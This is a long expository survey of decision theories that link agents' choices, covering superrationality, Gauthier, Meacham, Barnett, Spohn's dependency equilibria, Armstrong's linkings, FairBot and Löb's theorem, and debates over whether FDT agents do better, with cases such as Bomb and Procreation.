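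## Other theories that count links between agents' reasoning

Several philosophers and game theorists outside functional decision theory also think that an agent should count the link between her choice and her twin's. They have tried to justify cooperation or one-boxing, mostly without counterlogicals. They differ over what the agent should imagine changing when she compares her options.

### Superrationality

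Douglas Hofstadter proposed superrationality in 1983. Suppose two fully rational people face a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma, and each knows that the other is fully rational. Any argument that persuades one will persuade the other, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation, so each should cooperate. Lawrence Davis had published a similar argument in 1977, based on the "mirror principle" that people in the same decision situation act in the same way.

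The weak step in the argument is from "we will choose alike" to "I should choose as if for both of us". Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, agrees that cooperation is rational but finds the argument too quick, because two players who both defect also satisfy the mirror principle. Two causal decision theorists can know that they will choose alike and still defect. If reason requires defecting, two rational players can't both cooperate, just as one can't exploit the other.

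In the vitamins case, suppose that everyone with the healthy genes takes vitamins and nobody else does. The only possible outcomes are then that the agent takes vitamins and stays healthy, which is worth 9, or that she doesn't and falls ill, which is worth 1. If she should choose the better of the possible outcomes, she should take the vitamins. Hofstadter's argument therefore needs a reason to treat a fellow reasoner differently from a gene, and symmetry alone doesn't provide one.

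Superrationality also applies only where "the same choice" has a clear meaning. In an asymmetrical game, the players have no matching options. Newcomb's problem is asymmetrical too, since the predictor doesn't choose between boxes. Superrationality therefore recommends one-boxing only if the prediction comes from something like a replica of the agent, facing the same choice.

Psychologists have found that people tend to expect others to choose as they do. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus write in *Dependency Equilibria* that economists usually treat this expectation as a bias or as "magical thinking", the mistaken belief that one's own choice influences the other player's. But a player can expect the other to choose the same way without believing in such influence, so the expectation need not be a mistake.

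### Choosing a disposition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compares dispositions instead of acts, asking which of two dispositions a self-interested person should want to have. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the best expected result for her at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people if she expects them to cooperate in return and expects to benefit from the arrangement, and otherwise defects.

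If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, the answer is easy. Constrained maximisers cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, so they do better. Gauthier also considers people who can judge each other only imperfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, and he exploits her. With the payoffs from Aomame's game, where mutual defection pays 1 dollar, the expected payoffs are:

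Constrained maximiser: 1 + 4rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 9rq

Suppose successful cooperation adds 4 dollars, being exploited costs 1, and exploiting someone adds 9. The constrained maximiser then does better if p/q is greater than 2 + 1/(4r), where p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, q is the chance that a constrained maximiser is fooled when it meets an exploiter, and r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as they are fooled.

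This comparison varies the agent's disposition and holds fixed other people's dispositions and their skill at judging hers. Her disposition benefits her through its ordinary causal effects on how they treat her, so the argument involves no counterlogicals. She cooperates with a twin whom she recognises as another constrained maximiser. By the same reasoning, she should want to be disposed to take one box if a Newcomb predictor can detect that disposition.

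It doesn't follow that she should act on the disposition once she has gained its benefit. Barnett discusses a well-known counterexample from Parfit. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats don't work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit says that what the man does under its influence is not.

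Barnett replies that the man's later behaviour is rational because it belongs to the best plan. Part of what protects the children is that the man won't report the robber's number plate. An agent who chooses by policy would keep to this part of the plan even without the drug, which he takes only because the robber has no other way to tell what he will do. A causal theorist would report the number as soon as it was safe, since by then nothing he does can endanger his children. So the disagreement, as in Parfit's hitchhiker case, is over whether an agent should hold the past fixed when deciding whether to carry out their part.

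Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes Gauthier's theory as one that keeps the aim of maximising but doesn't require each act to be the best at the time of choice. Greene argues that straightforward maximisers do badly because other people can reliably predict them, and therefore also likens the hitchhiker's problem to the transparent version of Newcomb's. Greene instead proposes inceptive maximisation, which tells an agent to carry out the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. An agent who follows this rule leaves the thousand dollars behind even when she can see the million.

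### Cohesive expected utility

Greene's proposal raises the question of what the agent should take herself to know at the beginning. Christopher Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory (2010) has her judge from the credences she would have had with no evidence at all. She chooses a comprehensive strategy, a function that assigns an available act to every combination of credences, utilities and options she might have. As Barnett presents it, the cohesive expected utility of a strategy π is:

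EU(π) = Σᵢ Cr(ICᵢ) × Σₒ ICᵢ(o : π) × U(o)

Each ICᵢ is a credence function that the agent might have started with, and Cr(ICᵢ) is her present credence that she did start with it. U(o) is the utility of outcome o. Meacham doesn't specify how to interpret the colon, which can mean "given that she follows π" or, in a causal sense, "if she were to follow π". The initial credences stay fixed as the strategy varies. An agent who follows the theory acts as she would have bound herself to act if she had had the chance, which is why Meacham calls the theory cohesive.

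The two readings lead to the same choices as MacDermott and colleagues' updateless EDT and updateless CDT. The agent takes one box on both readings, as long as the predictor responds to her strategy, but she cooperates with her twin only on the first reading. Neither reading requires a counterlogical, since she could have followed a different strategy.

According to Barnett, Greene objects that the theory changes the wrong thing. One-boxers think the agent should consider what would have been best at an earlier time, but not that she should forget what she has learned. If she knows from long experience how the predictor works, that is relevant, but her initial credences don't include it. It is also hard to say what anyone's credences would be without any evidence.

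### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory avoids this difficulty by using the agent's current credences. It adds a node called POLICY to the causal graph, which represents what kind of agent she is in the problem she faces. An arrow runs from this node to her act, and others run to whatever responds to the kind of agent she is, such as a prediction or a simulation. She then intervenes on her policy instead of her act:

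EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = do a in this problem)) × U(o)

With an infallible predictor, a policy of one-boxing causes the box to be full and is worth $1,000,000, while a policy of two-boxing is worth $1,000. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes, because her policy has no effect on whether she has the lesion. She doesn't need counterlogicals, because she supposes only that she is a different kind of agent.

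Barnett's agent also cooperates with her twin, but only because Barnett has her treat it as fixed that they both use the same decision function, whatever that function is. Without that assumption, changing her policy would not change her twin's, and she would defect.

How much a policy covers matters too. In an example that Barnett owes to Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs 600 dollars and is worth 550 to the agent. If she preregistered last year, she gets a discount of 100, but she can't remember whether she did. Let p be her credence that she preregistered. Signing up is worth:

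50p − 50 × (1 − p) = 100p − 50

She should therefore sign up only if p is at least 0.5. But the best complete policy is to preregister and then sign up, and an agent who carried out the remaining step of that policy would sign up however small p was. Barnett avoids this by having her choose only between the policies of signing up and not signing up, with the same credence about what she did last year under both. Barnett argues that if the case makes her uncertain about what she did last year, she can't control what she did by choosing now.

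A causal theorist can use that reply against Barnett. The predictor also examined the agent before she began to deliberate. Barnett says that in choosing to one-box, the agent chooses to have been a one-boxer all along. The causal theorist says her choice only reveals what she was like when the predictor examined her. To answer this, Barnett must explain how a present decision can be connected to a past prediction without affecting it.

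### Why Spohn thinks causal theorists should one-box

Wolfgang Spohn gives such an account by treating the agent's decision as an event with several effects, an idea that builds on his view of planning. In *Strategic Rationality*, he argues that a strategy should assign acts to the agent's possible future decision situations, rather than to external situations such as positions on a chessboard, as is usually assumed. A decision situation consists of the agent's beliefs, her desires and anything else that determines what it is rational for her to do. People can judge some of their possible future points of view to be better than others and plan accordingly. A former smoker refuses a cigarette because she is afraid of becoming addicted again, and Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he knows what the Sirens will make him want.

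A decision situation can also have effects besides the act it leads to. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a woman 10,000 dollars if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. By noon she will have no reason to drink it, and she already knows this, so it seems that she can't form the intention.

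Spohn agrees that she should not drink if she leaves the decision until noon. But she can decide before midnight, and in his view being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Her decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. As a result, she gets 10,000 dollars and a few hours of illness, so she should decide to drink, and at noon she does.

Spohn applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and her act, deciding to one-box is better by ordinary causal standards. Spohn's graph is similar to the one in Eells's extended tickle defence, which leads to two-boxing, but Spohn removes the unknown earlier factor that, in Eells's version, causes both the prediction and the decision.

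Spohn counts a correlation between an act and a state only if the agent's own decision causes both. In the usual smoking lesion problem, he agrees with other causal theorists that the agent should smoke. In a variant, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. Spohn thinks that a rational person in this case should not have the desire and should not smoke.

The agent also needs a simpler graph for choosing an act. Spohn makes one by removing the decision node and drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction. This arrow runs backwards in time, but it stands only for the common cause that was removed. If a decision has a side effect that comes after the act, Spohn draws an arrow from the act to the side effect, and he sees no reason to treat earlier side effects differently. A stricter causal theorist can agree that the timing is irrelevant and leave out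 both arrows, since the act causes neither side effect.

Another problem is that the agent in Newcomb's story may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, after the prediction, whereas in the toxin puzzle someone asks the woman to decide early. Spohn suggests that the agent was committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this by deliberating, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his argument. If she makes up her mind only in front of the boxes, her decision comes too late to cause the prediction, and by his own standard she should take both.

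### Dependency equilibria

Spohn extends the idea to two people who are both deciding. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Players in such an equilibrium treat each other's choices as independent. Spohn drops this assumption, so each player's choice may be evidence about the other's. He defines a dependency equilibrium as a joint probability distribution over the players' acts. Each player's expected utility is calculated conditional on her act, and every act with positive probability must have the highest expected utility of those open to her.

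The following distribution is a dependency equilibrium for Aomame and her twin. (Spohn uses different payoffs, but the method is the same.)

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Aomame cooperates | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| Aomame defects | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Each of them cooperates with probability 1/2. If Aomame cooperates, her twin does so with probability 5/7, and if she defects, her twin cooperates with probability 2/7. Her expected payoffs in dollars are:

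Cooperate: 5/7 × 5 + 2/7 × 0 = 25/7

Defect: 2/7 × 10 + 5/7 × 1 = 25/7

Both options are worth about 3.57, so neither player would do better by changing her choice. If they treated their choices as independent, defecting would always give each player a better result, so the only Nash equilibrium would be for both to defect.

Certain cooperation by both players is also a dependency equilibrium. Defection then has probability 0, so Spohn defines its expected utility as a limit over distributions that approach certainty. Let b be the limit of the probability that the twin cooperates if Aomame defects. Cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 1 + 9b, so she has no reason to defect if b is at most 4/9. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium if each player thinks the other has at most a one-fifth chance of cooperating when they cooperate themselves. To recommend cooperation, Spohn and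 colleagues need a further rule that rational players choose an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for everybody.

Some dependency equilibria are much worse than this. Suppose two players get 2 each if both press the left button, 1 each if both press the right, and nothing if they press different buttons. If each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, both buttons are worth 0 to her. Neither has a reason to change, so they are in equilibrium. Letting players' beliefs depend on each other makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't ensure that those beliefs are good ones to have.

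Causal theorists object that a player's choice can't depend on her opponent's while his also depends on hers. Spohn and colleagues reply that the players' states of mind can have a common history. Two criminals who have worked together for years may have come to expect similar things of each other, and they can keep these expectations when the police put them in separate cells. Spohn adds that the players remain free to break the connection, in which case they defect. A causal theorist will ask why a player shouldn't break it, since she would gain if she alone did so.

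This account also differs from FDT, which supposes a different output of the decision function for the same input. Spohn and colleagues keep the function, which they call the "rational law", and consider different states of mind as inputs to it. They therefore don't need counterlogicals, but their explanation requires something that connects the players' states of mind, so it doesn't extend to two agents who reason alike by coincidence.

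### Self-confirming linkings

Agents can also create a dependence between their decisions by believing in it. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both do the same". A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true whenever they both believe it.

Suppose Aomame and her twin both believe that they will choose alike. Each compares the 5 dollars she would get by cooperating with the 1 she would get by defecting, and cooperates, so the belief is true. If they instead both believe that they will choose differently, each compares the 0 she would get by cooperating with the 10 she would get by defecting. Both then defect, which makes the belief false, so only the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming.

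An agent who follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility on the assumption that their decisions are linked. She varies both decisions together and holds the linking fixed. She doesn't need a counterlogical, because she uses the linking only to determine which pairs of choices to compare. Armstrong presents the theory as a version of updateless decision theory and FDT for problems in which an agent is unsure which of several copies she is.

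One of these is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. They erase her memory in between, so she can't tell the two awakenings apart. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays 1 pound if the coin landed tails. Suppose all her money goes to a single cause. If the price is x pounds and she decides as if for both awakenings, buying is worth:

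0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

She therefore buys at any price below two thirds of a pound. If she counted only one purchase, she would pay no more than 50 pence. Armstrong can reach the two-thirds figure without deciding what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

The agents don't have to be identical. Suppose each has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more, perhaps because she likes its colour. If the price is below two thirds of a pound or more than 5 pence above that, they can safely assume that they will choose alike, because liking the colour wouldn't change what either of them does. At prices in between, making this assumption can make it false, since an agent who likes the colour would buy and one who doesn't would refuse.

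Self-confirmation alone doesn't determine which linking agents should accept, however. Armstrong notes that causal theorists can also be seen as accepting a linking, namely that the other agent will act as if the two decisions were independent. Two agents who both believe this will defect, which confirms their belief. When agents differ, they may also disagree about which linking divides the gains fairly, so Armstrong says the theory is incomplete without an agreed way of dividing them. He claims only that his agents can secure certain gains, not that everyone is rationally required to reason as they do.

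The definition doesn't cover Newcomb's problem directly, because the predictor need not believe in any linking. If the agent assumes that the prediction will match her choice, she takes one box, and an accurate predictor makes her assumption true. She takes a greater risk with a twin, because if she accepts the linking and he doesn't, he can defect and leave her with nothing. She needs to know that he would accept it too, but he may be waiting to find out the same thing about her.

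### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can get around this difficulty if they can inspect one another. In the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an act. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 5 dollars in Aomame's game. If one player submitted anything else, the other player's program would defect and the first player would get at most 1 dollar, so neither has a reason to switch.

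Each player compares the programs she could submit while holding the other player's program fixed. Her choice affects what the other program does because that program will read hers, so a causal theorist can accept the reasoning without any counterlogical. Likewise, if a Newcomb predictor will read her program, she should submit one that takes one box. The weakness is that the programs must match exactly, so two that differ only in a variable's name will defect against each other.

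*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and co-authors, replaces this comparison of texts with a search for proofs. The paper's program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that is strong enough for reasoning about programs. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act, so one might expect both searches to fail.

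They succeed because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove "if □P, then P", they also prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. The proof then goes as follows:

1. From the programs' code, the axioms prove that A is true exactly if □B is, and that B is true exactly if □A is.
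2. Let P be the statement "A and B". If P is provable, then so are A and B separately, since each follows from P. So □P implies □A and □B.
3. By the first step, □B implies A and □A implies B. So □P implies both A and B, which together are P. The axioms can prove all this, so they prove "if □P, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
5. It follows that A and B are both provable. Each program finds the proof about its opponent and cooperates.

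Löb's proof shows that the fourth step does not need to assume that the programs will cooperate, though it may appear to. The proof constructs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then P", where □L means that L is provable. Suppose L is provable. Then "if □L, then P" is also provable, and so is □L, because any proof that exists can be verified from the axioms. Together these make P provable, and since □P implies P, P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true, which is what L states. This argument can itself be carried out from the axioms, so L is provable, and therefore P is too.

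FairBot can cooperate with a program whose text differs from its own, as long as it can prove that the program will cooperate with it. It defects against a program that always defects, because it can't prove from consistent axioms that such a program cooperates. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that program by defecting. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and can also prove, using slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits programs that always cooperate.

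The argument also applies to a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor fills the box if and only if it can prove that the agent will take just that box, and the agent takes just that box if and only if she can prove that it is full. The same five steps show that the box is full and that she takes just that box.

Two FairBots can prove that both will cooperate, so unlike Hofstadter's reasoners, they don't have to assume that they will choose alike. They also don't need counterlogicals, because neither has to work out what the other would do if it itself defected. But FairBot follows a fixed rule instead of comparing the expected utilities of its options, and the proof doesn't show that a rational agent should adopt that rule. Someone deciding whether to submit FairBot still has to compare it with other programs, which she can do by causal reasoning if her opponent will read whatever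 she submits.

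## Do agents who follow functional decision theory do better, and does that make them rational?

Someone choosing a program to play against other programs wants the one that will earn the most. Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) judge decision theories in a similar way. Their main argument is:

1. Across fair problems, agents who follow FDT end up with more utility on average than agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT).
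2. If the followers of one theory do better across fair problems than the followers of another, that is a reason to favour the first theory.
3. So there is a reason to favour FDT.

The argument is older than FDT. One-boxers used to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and Lewis replied in a 1981 paper titled *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that this argument gives evidential theorists only limited support, because when both boxes are transparent they take both and end up as poor as causal theorists. Functional theorists take one box in either version, so they can put the question to both evidential and causal theorists.

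### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene defends the second premise by comparing decision theorists to scientists who test drugs. A scientist varies one thing, holds fixed whatever it doesn't affect, and measures the result. Decision theorists do this in thought, but they have to decide whether to vary the agent's act or the theory she uses to choose it.

Greene illustrates the difference with James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday, a psychologist offers a woman a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put 1,000,000 dollars in her bank account if he predicted that she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept it. If the experimenter varies only her act, Friday's deposit stays the same, and accepting leaves her 1,000 dollars richer than refusing. If the experimenter instead varies her decision theory before Friday, the deposit varies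 too. Women whose theory recommends refusing usually get a million dollars, while those whose theory recommends accepting usually get only the bill.

Both results are correct, so Greene needs a reason to judge rationality by the second experiment. He argues that lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from reaching their goals, but it would be odd if being rational did so too. Among people with the same abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should therefore count as the most rational. Greene had already argued in his dissertation that rational decisions are those that reliably produce value given the agent's beliefs, much as some philosophers hold that justified beliefs come from methods that reliably lead to the truth.

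He also draws on an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Most real people say "heads" and do better. Schelling concluded that the best rule available is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

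According to Greene, a test is fair only if the agent's beliefs match the real chances, she has unlimited power to calculate, and her rewards do not depend on which theory she follows as such. The last condition is close to Yudkowsky's restriction to decision-determined problems. If a demon killed followers of CDT, that would not be evidence against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug would not show that the drug doesn't work.

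By this method, an agent should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion. She should also buy the random coin in Death in Damascus, because people who buy it survive more often.

Greene's support for FDT is limited, however. He calls it promising but suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. His experiments also measure only the causal effects of having a theory. If an experimenter changes only Aomame's theory, her twin's choice stays the same, and she earns more by defecting. Greene's method therefore supports one-boxing more clearly than it supports cooperating with a twin.

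### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists accept that one-boxers get richer, but they deny that this shows two-boxers are irrational. A woman who is going to accept the psychologist's bill probably has no million in her account on Monday. In that case, she would have gone home with nothing if she had refused the bill. The psychologist rewards a disposition that she didn't have on Friday, so he was never going to give her the million. On this view, she should compare what she got with what she could have got in her own circumstances, not with what other people got in better ones.

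Some causal theorists say the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Greene replies that the predictor rewards people he expects to refuse the bill, whatever their reasons. If causal theorists think the best act is always the rational one, Greene says, they should accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off. That position is consistent, but it means rejecting the second premise.

Schwarz also questions the first premise, because the result depends on which agents we compare. Among people who see a million dollars in a transparent box, followers of CDT leave with 1,001,000 dollars and followers of FDT with 1,000,000. Among people who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer 1 dollar, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Followers of FDT do better overall only because they see more full boxes and receive fewer threats.

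Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count these effects when they come from the agent's own dispositions, as an engineer trying to build a successful agent would. But he thinks refusing to pay the dollar once the threat has arrived is "insane". He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

### Topper's evolutionary simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) hoped to settle the question with a computer simulation. In each generation, agents played many rounds of a game. About 1 per cent of them then reproduced and 1 per cent died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1 per cent changed type at random. Topper left out EDT because of its "problems and unpopularity".

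The first game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that paid 7 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 10 and the other player got 1. The population started with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperated, and agents who always defected, as followers of CDT would. Each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. Given these numbers, the FDT agents cooperated if the signal read "FDT" and otherwise defected. Topper's formulas give these expected payoffs for the first generation:

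| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector (CDT) | 4 | 10 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents did slightly worse than defectors against the first two types, because they sometimes misread the signal and cooperated. Their whole advantage came from meeting each other. Over many generations they came to dominate the population, and they also did well in six runs with random payoffs. They needed a signal that was right about 65 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent or below, they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents.

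FDT agents eventually took over even when CDT agents started with a large majority, but only if some agents changed type at random. Topper reports that the FDT agents began cooperating with each other when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they had defected like everyone else, so random changes of type, not higher earnings, must have increased their numbers to that level.

The second game was the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99 per cent of the time. An FDT agent could expect 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, and a CDT agent 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over. If the large prize is H and the small one is L, one-boxing earns more on average when the predictor's accuracy is above H/(2H − L), which is about 53 per cent here. Below that accuracy, FDT agents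 also take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents. FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs with random prizes and accuracies.

In the third game, each player tried to guess two thirds of the average of all the guesses, which could range from 0 to 100. The players were FDT agents, CDT agents and agents who guessed at random. With equal numbers of each, the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and the CDT agents guessed 23.68. The population eventually settled at about 78 per cent FDT agents and 22 per cent CDT agents.

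This last result depends heavily on how Topper programmed the CDT agents. When estimating the average, each CDT agent ignored the other CDT agents because it regarded its own guess as independent of theirs. But a causal theorist can regard another person's choice as independent of her own and still predict it. If the CDT agents had predicted each other correctly, both groups would have guessed 20 and done equally well. Topper admits that this part of the model is "rather shallow".

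The Newcomb result follows from the rule that the predictor usually fills the box for one-boxers. Causal theorists already accept that one-boxers do better under that rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, Topper programmed FDT agents to make the same choice when they received the same signal. Agents who cooperated with their own kind out of habit, or because they were Gauthier's constrained maximisers, would have earned just as much. An evidential theorist who recognised the correlation could have cooperated too.

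Topper's simulation also had no impostors, agents who give off the FDT signal as often as real FDT agents but always defect. An impostor would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against an FDT agent, compared with 6.7 for another FDT agent. The simulation shows that cooperating with recognisable cooperators can spread, but not that FDT is the best reason for doing so.

Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced cooperation by changing what agents want instead. With Topper's payoffs, a causal theorist who cared about the other player's score as much as her own would always cooperate, because cooperating raises the joint total from 11 to 14 if he cooperates and from 8 to 11 if he defects. But she would do as badly as Topper's cooperators. To succeed, she would have to care mainly about people who were likely to cooperate in return.

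### Bomb

MacAskill's Bomb is a case in which following FDT can lead an agent to choose certain death. She must take one of two open boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb that will burn her to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her choice and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulated agent took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb and knows from a note that the predictor expected her to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice won't affect how anyone treats her later.

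Causal and evidential theorists pay the 100 dollars. A functional theorist compares two responses to seeing a bomb. Let V be the value of her life in dollars. If her response is to go left, she dies only if the predictor has made a mistake. If her response is to go right, she pays 100 dollars unless the predictor has made a mistake, in which case the left box is safe and she can take it for nothing. Her expected losses are:

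Left: 10⁻²⁴ × V

Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × 100

She takes the left box unless V is above about 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times the annual output of the world economy. V is the value of her life implied by the small risks she would accept, so it can be finite even though she might refuse any sum in exchange for certain death. For example, someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for 10 dollars acts as if her life were worth 10 million dollars.

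On average, followers of FDT do better in Bomb. Almost all of them find the left box safe and save 100 dollars, while nearly every follower of CDT has to pay. The case therefore doesn't refute the first premise if one counts everyone who faces the problem. It does challenge the second, because a follower of FDT who sees the bomb will burn to death by following a policy that has already failed in her case.

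Commenters on Schmied's recent post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, give several replies. One is that a follower of FDT will almost never see the bomb. This is true, but another defender in the thread admits that FDT's supporters still have to say what she should do if she does see it, and why.

A more promising reply is that she may be the predictor's simulation. A simulated agent sees a bomb every time, but a real agent who would go left sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases. If she can't tell which she is, she should be almost certain she is the simulation, and that going left will save the real agent 100 dollars. But a causal theorist who cared about the real agent could then go left too. The reply also fails if the agent knows she is real, or if the predictor used a method other than simulation. Schmied's version of the case leaves out the simulation.

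A third commenter objects to the charge that functional theorists are trying to change the past. On this view, the agent's decision determines how probable her situation was all along. If she would go left, it was always nearly impossible for her to see a bomb. Critics of functional decision theory can agree about that probability and still think that she should now base her choice on what she can see.

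### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation case, an agent who follows FDT must decide whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would rather live miserably than not exist. She also has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose that a life without children is worth 10 to her, a miserable life with children is worth 2, and never having existed is worth 0. Let d be the probability that her father's choice would have matched hers if FDT had recommended something different, and suppose that otherwise he would have had her anyway. For a functional theorist, her options are worth:

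Have children: 2

Don't have children: d × 0 + (1 − d) × 10 = 10(1 − d)

She has children if d is above 0.8. A causal theorist with the same father treats her own existence as settled, has no children, and gets 10.

Defenders of FDT can reply that Procreation is an unfair problem. Schwarz quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming an advantage only where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her own actual and counterfactual behaviour. In Procreation, the outcome also depends on what her father did. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the outcome also depends on what the twin does. If the twin's choice counts as part of Aomame's behaviour because they use the same decision function, the father's choice should count as part of his daughter's. Defenders who exclude Procreation therefore need a reason that doesn't also exclude the twin prisoner's dilemma, which is one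 of FDT's main successes.

Another possible reply is to compare whole families. If the father had followed CDT, he would have had no children, and the agent would not exist. Members of FDT families get 2, which they prefer to nothing. Greene doesn't discuss this case, but his method gives this reply little support. He holds that when a prediction comes before an agent's birth, her decision theory can't affect it, so an experiment that varies the prediction tests whatever produced her instead of her theory. The same applies to her father's choice. If an experimenter holds that choice fixed, as she would hold the lesion fixed in the smoking case, an agent who follows CDT does better.

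The defender could also doubt that a father and daughter would ever be alike enough in their beliefs and wants for d to exceed 0.8. Such cases may be rare, but that doesn't change what FDT recommends when d is that high.

### Do the two theories answer different questions?

MacAskill suggests that FDT and CDT may not conflict. A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act rational, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing acts. A causal theorist can hold that the rational act is the one with the best expected effects and still want to follow, or build into a machine, a procedure that sometimes selects other acts. If FDT is only a procedure, she can accept that it is often a good one to have.

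The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar view in a comment on Schmied's post. He thinks CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT correctly identifies the rational decision algorithm. In his view, Newcomb problems show that the best algorithm doesn't always select the best act. He compares this to the conflict in ethics between judging single acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs.

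A reply apparently written by Yudkowsky rejects this reading. He says that a functional theorist compares different outputs of the algorithm she has, not different algorithms she might have had. The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also presents FDT as a theory of which act to perform. On that view, functional and causal theorists give incompatible answers to the same question.

Schmied offers a way to keep most of FDT's advice without this dispute. Almost everyone agrees that it can be useful to commit in advance to some acts, such as refusing blackmailers. Schmied proposes a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to be committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case and takes the left box in Bomb, out of something like loyalty to her past self. She can admit that these acts are irrational when she performs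 them. Yudkowsky and Soares give this reading some support, since, as Greene notes, they say that FDT agents act as they would ideally have precommitted to act.

But an agent can only commit at a particular time. Suppose a causal theorist makes the great commitment on Monday. By her own reasoning, it can't affect a predictor who examined her on Sunday, so she has no reason to commit to one-boxing in that case. Yudkowsky replies that the resulting theory, which he calls "Son-of-CDT", differs from FDT and loses to anyone who committed earlier. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted them accurately enough before they made such a commitment. The two theories still differ in principle. In Procreation, for example, the agent can't commit before she exists, so the commitment reading gives her no reason to have children.

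Commitment also doesn't explain why Aomame should cooperate with her twin, since her private commitment has no effect on what her twin does. Schmied acknowledges that an agent still needs a separate account of how similar agents' choices depend on each other. The commitment reading therefore leaves out the link between agents that distinguishes FDT from a theory of planning.

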